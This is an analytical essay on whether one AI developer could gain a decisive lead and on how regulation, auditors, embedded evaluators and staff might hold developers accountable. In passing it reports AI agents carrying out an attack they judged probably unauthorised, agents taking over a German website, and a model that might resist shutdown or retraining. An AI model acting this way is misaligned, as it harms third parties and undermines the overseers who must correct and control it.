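Computing power limits how much AI research can speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better training algorithms contribute a factor of about 3, and improvements made after the main training contribute roughly another 3, for a combined factor of about 40.

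An AI researcher could quickly improve the software, but new chips and data centres would still take time. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal multiplication, software accounts for about 59 per cent of the yearly growth and computing power for 41 per cent. If software progress became ten times faster and computing power grew no faster than before, overall progress would be

0.41 + 0.59 × 10 ≈ 6.3 times as fast

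The three-month lead in the example would then grow to about 24 points instead of 37.5, if index scores rise in step with this kind of growth.

Even this may be too high, because improving software also requires experiments on large numbers of chips. If experiments that AI cannot shorten take up a fifth of a research project's time, the project can go at most five times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. Experiments would slow a leader less if it had far more chips than its rivals.

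Theft could close a gap very quickly, because the thief would get a model that is both a better product and better at research. Suppose the follower steals the leader's model halfway through the three months of tenfold progress, which brings it level with the leader. If it then advances only five times faster than normal because it has fewer chips, it ends the period about 9 points behind instead of 37.5.

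Followers can also learn from a leader's model through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to a headline listed in *Competition in artificial intelligence*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, but followers' low budgets suggest they learn a lot from the leaders.

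Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. This has helped keep the American developers close in capability. It would help less if AI did most of the research, because fewer people would understand the methods well enough to repeat them elsewhere.

Imitation also becomes harder if the leader stops releasing its best models. Imitation has worked partly because developers needed customers and soon sold whatever they had built. A developer might not sell a model if it expected to gain more by using it for its own research. The record of the past two years would then be a poor guide to what happened next.

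Finally, the leader may have to stop. OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face gave its rivals time. A government could also impose a pause or force a company to share its technology. A faster leader would lose more progress with each week of delay. At ten times the normal pace, it would lose over 12 points in a one-month pause.

### Whether research has started to speed up

AI already does a good deal of developers' work. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. By its count, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures warrant some caution.

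Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work in no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace in this way. The gain could be smaller if people spend time checking its output, or larger if AI also helps them with the parts they still lead.

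Public benchmark scores are consistent with Anthropic's finding. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the usual 15. If AI had already made research several times faster, the best scores should have risen much more quickly, unless companies were holding back their strongest models or the easiest improvements were running out at the same time.

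The rapid rise in Anthropic's figure matters more than its present level. Under the same simple calculation, research would be twice as fast if AI led 50 per cent of the work, and ten times as fast if it led 90 per cent. Most of the acceleration would come as the share neared 100 per cent, so a company could move quickly from a modest gain to a very large one. However, the last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the first quarter.

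### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including states. OpenAI's year-long lead with GPT-4 gave it most of the market but nothing like that kind of power, because the model could do too little. A lead would be decisive only if the AI could do things that matter in a conflict and its owner used it before anyone else could respond.

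Hacking could probably produce results soonest, since an AI can look for weaknesses in software without building anything. Weapons take longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that research will accelerate most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Suppose a weapon normally takes ten years to develop, half for design and half for building and testing. If AI makes only the design work ten times faster, the weapon still takes five and a half years. Rivals three months behind would have plenty of time to catch up.

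Cotra's scenario, in which a company privately develops weapons that threaten the US military, would require much faster work than this. How likely that is depends on how quickly AI improves once it can do the research, which nobody knows, and on whether AI could speed up factories and testing or do without them.

A government can stop a company by cutting off its electricity, blocking its chip deliveries, arresting its executives or taking it over. The US government has already punished one AI developer, Anthropic, for refusing its demands, although a court later ruled that the action was unlawful.

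These powers are useful only if officials notice the danger in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times faster while people think and meet at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A government that got most of its technical advice from the leading company would find it even harder to act quickly against that company.

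The government might instead take control of the company, as Linch expects, and use its lead against other countries. The lead between countries would then be the one that mattered. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. At ten times the usual pace of progress, a seven-month lead would be worth about 87 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Competition between American companies would do little to reduce that lead.

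### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

The most useful figure would be the capability gap between the best and second-best developers' models, dated by when each developer began using its model internally. Companies could give these dates to an auditor without releasing the models. If the gap stayed at a few points while AI took over most of the research, Cotra's concern would look much less urgent. If the gap grew with each generation, that would support the concern, especially if the leader had also begun to wait longer before selling its models.

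Developers could run an experiment to measure directly how much their AI models speed up research. They could randomly assign half of a large set of research tasks to teams with the newest internal model and half to teams with an older one, then record how long each task took. Repeating the experiment every six months would show whether the benefit was growing. The tasks would have to include large experiments, or the results would not reflect how much limited computing power slows research.

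Prices would help settle the economists' disagreement. If Furman is right, the price of a given ability should keep falling and profit margins should stay low. If Smith is right, customers in cybersecurity and trading should pay more and more for the newest model, while older models remain cheap. An average price for all AI could hide this difference, so researchers would need to track the price of the best model separately. They should also record how many developers stay within three months of the leader when investment falls, because plentiful investment can keep a weak competitor going for years.

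## Whether law, auditors and staff can hold developers to the public interest

If one developer pulls ahead, its rivals and customers will have less power to restrain it, so restraint will depend more on governments, auditors and the developer's own staff. Hibbard thought that wealthy developers would serve the public only under outside pressure, and his draft regulation relied on a popular movement to apply it. Dario Amodei, who runs one such developer, now partly agrees. He wrote in November 2026 that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

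### What the laws require

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them for serious risks to the public, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and training Grok 4 took about fifty times that many. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

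These powers mainly deter neglect, because a manager who wants to move staff from safety tests to a new product has to consider that an official may ask for the test results.

The fine is least threatening to a developer that is growing very fast, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in about $5 billion at most in 2025, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 was about $150 million. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned more than that every day. Google's parent company, with revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, could face a fine of $12 billion. An order to withdraw a model would cost any of these developers far more than the fine.

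The Act mostly leaves out models that a developer uses only for its own research and exempts systems built solely for military purposes. Davidson and colleagues fear a seizure of power from these same two sources, a company's internal AI and an automated army.

American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that both laws exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, though start-ups argue that this does not free them from the burden.

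A published plan helps outsiders notice goal drift because they can see when the company weakens the plan, but the company also writes it. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a company can give the state one document and use another "for real". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi also quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the framework written for the law has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

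### Who pays the auditor

An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its plan. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 under SB 315, and California adopted laws in autumn 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call for rigorous outside assessment of both security and safety at the leading companies in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

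Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors have an incentive to keep them as clients. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. This is the right question, although she runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' honesty depends on the way they are paid. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more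 honestly, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Illinois and California could copy this arrangement fairly easily. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy, because a second engineer can check the same chimney with a meter, but nobody has an equally good instrument for measuring an AI model's safety.

### Competition law

In September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios described it as an AI safety inquiry, so it may rest more on consumer law than on competition law. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also supposed to promote these companies' success, because he helps lead the government's Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring report that President Trump wants the group to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

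Competition law is best suited to reducing developers' dependence on a few suppliers. An agency can challenge an exclusive cloud contract or block a merger like the one between Apex and Paradox in the 80,000 Hours story. It generally can't punish a company for becoming dominant by making a better product, as a developer that pulled ahead through faster research would have done. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) calls competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient. Competing models may all run on the same company's cloud or chips.

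Antitrust law can also make it harder for developers to be cautious. Customers may regard an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) give developers legal advice on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption so that competitors can discuss common limits, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Officials would then have to distinguish agreements about testing from agreements that keep newcomers out. Meta and Nvidia suspect that the standards body the three largest laboratories are planning would keep newcomers out.

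### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised controls that monitor their models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

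CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date.

The dates let outsiders see which companies are late, but no official can penalise them. None of the four layers, as Crowell & Moring describe them, makes a company hold back a model when its auditor objects. The accord could still catch an honest mistake, such as a monitor that nobody had switched on, but it offers much less protection against a chief executive who controls the internal team and has friends on the board.

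### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for permanent outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination between companies in democracies on standards and pace, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone else's agreement, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same day that it had decided to do so. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

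Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators have desks, badges and company computers, and they can question staff directly. He compares them with the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. He wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). This access makes them more likely than an annual auditor to notice a model's hidden loyalty during training, or to ask why a company has restarted a dangerous test after two days.

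Anthropic has since given six employees of METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to that of its own risk team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent, for example by holding no Anthropic shares and taking no funding from the company. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except users' data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid METR to publish, but it can require METR to redact information in categories it defined beforehand. Anthropic is also talking to other evaluators, some of whom will need its permission to publish.

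thezvi thinks this falls short of the employee-like access that Amodei promised, because the companies turned out to have too much intellectual property to hide. The exception for architecture could matter, since a change in a model's design may make its reasoning harder to monitor. On the other hand, METR has questioned the methodology of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, so its staff are evidently willing to criticise.

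Anthropic invited these evaluators, however, and it can ask them to leave. A bank can't do that to its supervisor.

### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes writing such checks into law. The Decoder reported that Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing and an agency that could block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. The November essay adds embedded evaluators, risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the essay also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor.

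The wait is the most interesting of these proposals, because it would act directly on the process by which one developer might pull ahead. Suppose a generation of models takes T days to develop and must then wait w days before it can work on the next. Progress then runs at

T / (T + w)

of its former pace. With a wait of 90 days, a company that needs 180 days for each generation keeps 67 per cent of its speed. A company whose AI has cut this to 30 days keeps only 25 per cent. The rule would slow an intelligence explosion far more than it slows today's research, and nobody could complete more than about four generations a year. A developer could evade it by calling a new model a small update, or by fitting more improvement into each generation, so somebody would have to inspect the research itself.

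A government could also misuse the power to block a model. In February 2026 the US government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing certain military uses, and its threat would have been stronger if it could have withheld approval from the company's next model. Legislators could protect developers from a vindictive president by requiring strong evidence before an official blocks a model, but that requirement would also make it harder for a careful official to stop a reckless developer.

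Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No law required the delay, so it is slight evidence against Hibbard's claim, although Anthropic announced it just before a Congress more inclined to regulate was due to take office.

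### Employees

Staff see decisions long before any inspector does, so they can warn of both a gradual change of purpose and a plot. *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that many of them signed in July, said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). But asking a government for help doesn't commit staff to refusing any work themselves.

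Staff have achieved more by objecting to something specific. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a political network that opposes strict AI rules, and planned to give the same amount again. He withdrew after many OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

The law only partly protects employees who speak up. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, but it mainly covers people whose job is to manage such risks. Jacob Coxon trained models, so he might not have qualified, and he spoke to the public rather than to an official. Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

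Neither law compensates employees for shares they lose by leaving early. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had also told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

### Cotra's two rules

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. She turned to these rules because keeping several developers at about the same level would intensify the race between them and be hard to arrange.

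The sales rule would stop a leader from keeping its best research systems to itself. But it would also bring back some of the danger she wanted to avoid, because as followers caught up, the leader would have less time to be careful. Criminals could buy those systems too. Under a strict version of the rule, OpenAI would have had to sell the dangerous abilities it restricted in GPT-6 Astra, or stop using them itself.

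A rule that a company must sell a model as soon as its staff begin to use it would force the company to release the model before finishing its tests, because testing is itself internal use. If the law exempted testing, the company could describe much of its ordinary research as testing. It could also technically comply by charging an absurdly high price or keeping nearly all its chips for itself. An inspector would need to see what share of the model's use was internal and on what terms the company sold the rest.

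The rule that models must obey the law is meant to prevent power grabs. A model that followed it would refuse to help with an illegal coup, whoever gave the order. Cotra would add internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training a model not to follow the rule. The safety drawback is that the developer would lose some ability to correct its own model, which might resist a shutdown or a change in its training if it wrongly concluded that this was illegal. Legislators could exempt shutdowns and retraining, but a plotter would also use retraining to make a model loyal to himself, so an outside party would have to approve the changes.

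Developers may also be unable to comply. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway.

### Sharing the gains

Other proposals leave the developer in charge but give the public part of the money. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues described a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away a large share of its profits if those profits ever become enormous relative to the world economy.

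World output is about $120 trillion a year. Suppose that a clause takes nothing from the first 0.1 per cent of this in profit ($120 billion), 1 per cent of any profit between there and $1.2 trillion, and 20 per cent of everything above. A company with a profit of $100 billion would pay nothing. One with $3 trillion would pay

0.01 × $1.08 trillion + 0.2 × $1.8 trillion ≈ $371 billion

Companies can easily make such a promise early, because most of them will never have to pay. But the pressure to break it is greatest when payment comes due. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns worked similarly, and OpenAI dropped it when investors wanted ordinary shares. A company could make the promise harder to break by handing over shares at once. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi mentions that Anthropic recently made a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

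Money would soften the loss of wages that Kulveit and colleagues expect, but it wouldn't give the public any control over what a developer builds. Public computing power could provide a little control. Marciniak argues that universities and public-interest researchers need enough of it to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster in California, and the European Commission wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Each gigafactory would have a small fraction of the computing power that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Public clusters of this size could support independent checks on frontier models, but they couldn't produce a rival model.

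### Whether money can buy the rules

All of this assumes that governments will make good rules and enforce them, and the companies with the most to lose can spend heavily to prevent that. By their disclosures to Congress, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Election spending was much larger. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides in the 2026 midterms:

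| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others | Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other safety advocates |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The table uses NDTV Profit's figures, and Public First supplied its own total. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the committees backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z mainly want to block state AI rules and punish legislators who push them.

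The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal records that they spent $21.3 million on his primary. NDTV Profit, whose total was slightly higher, reported that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, even though his side spent more.

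Voters had also turned against the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Hibbard had accepted that lobbying usually decides policy where the public takes no interest, but that condition did not hold for AI in 2026.

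A US law needs a majority in the House, normally 60 of the 100 senators, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so an opponent can block it at any one of these points. If a bill had an even chance at each of three stages, it would pass one time in eight, and a lobby that halved its chance at any one stage would halve its overall chance. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

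The money on both sides also comes largely from people who profit from AI. Even a company that sincerely wants regulation may prefer the kind that suits it. Amodei says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Yet a draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that thezvi did not consider it clearly better than no bill.

Voters may not learn who is paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. Individual donors can spend far more than either network. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer, put over $445 million into the election, although his money went to many causes besides AI.

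### Controls in force and controls only promised

By early December 2026, most of these checks had hardly begun:

| Control | Status | Good evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission makes a developer change or withdraw a model against its wishes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state penalises a company for breaking its own plan |
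| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Companies report serious incidents before journalists find them |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | A second auditor, whom the company did not choose, reaches the same findings |
| FTC investigation | Under way | The agency makes a developer change its conduct |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines in December 2026 | A company delays a valuable release because its auditor objects |
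| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | They publish a damaging finding and keep their access |
| Waiting period, Cotra's rules and windfall clause | Proposals | None yet possible |

Comparing the incidents that companies report with those that other people discover would help show whether reporting laws work. In September 2026, according to Prothom Alo, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board, and that the company had kept this quiet. If journalists and victims keep finding such cases first, the laws are failing. A lack of fines would prove little, because it could mean either that developers obey or that officials don't look.

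In the clearest case so far of outsiders changing a frontier developer's plans, attorneys general used ordinary charity law, rather than any of these measures, to keep OpenAI under its non-profit. They had leverage because OpenAI needed their approval to complete its restructuring. Of the newer controls, the Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest to that leverage. American officials would gain something similar if Congress let them block a release, but no company needs a federal agency's permission to release a model yet.
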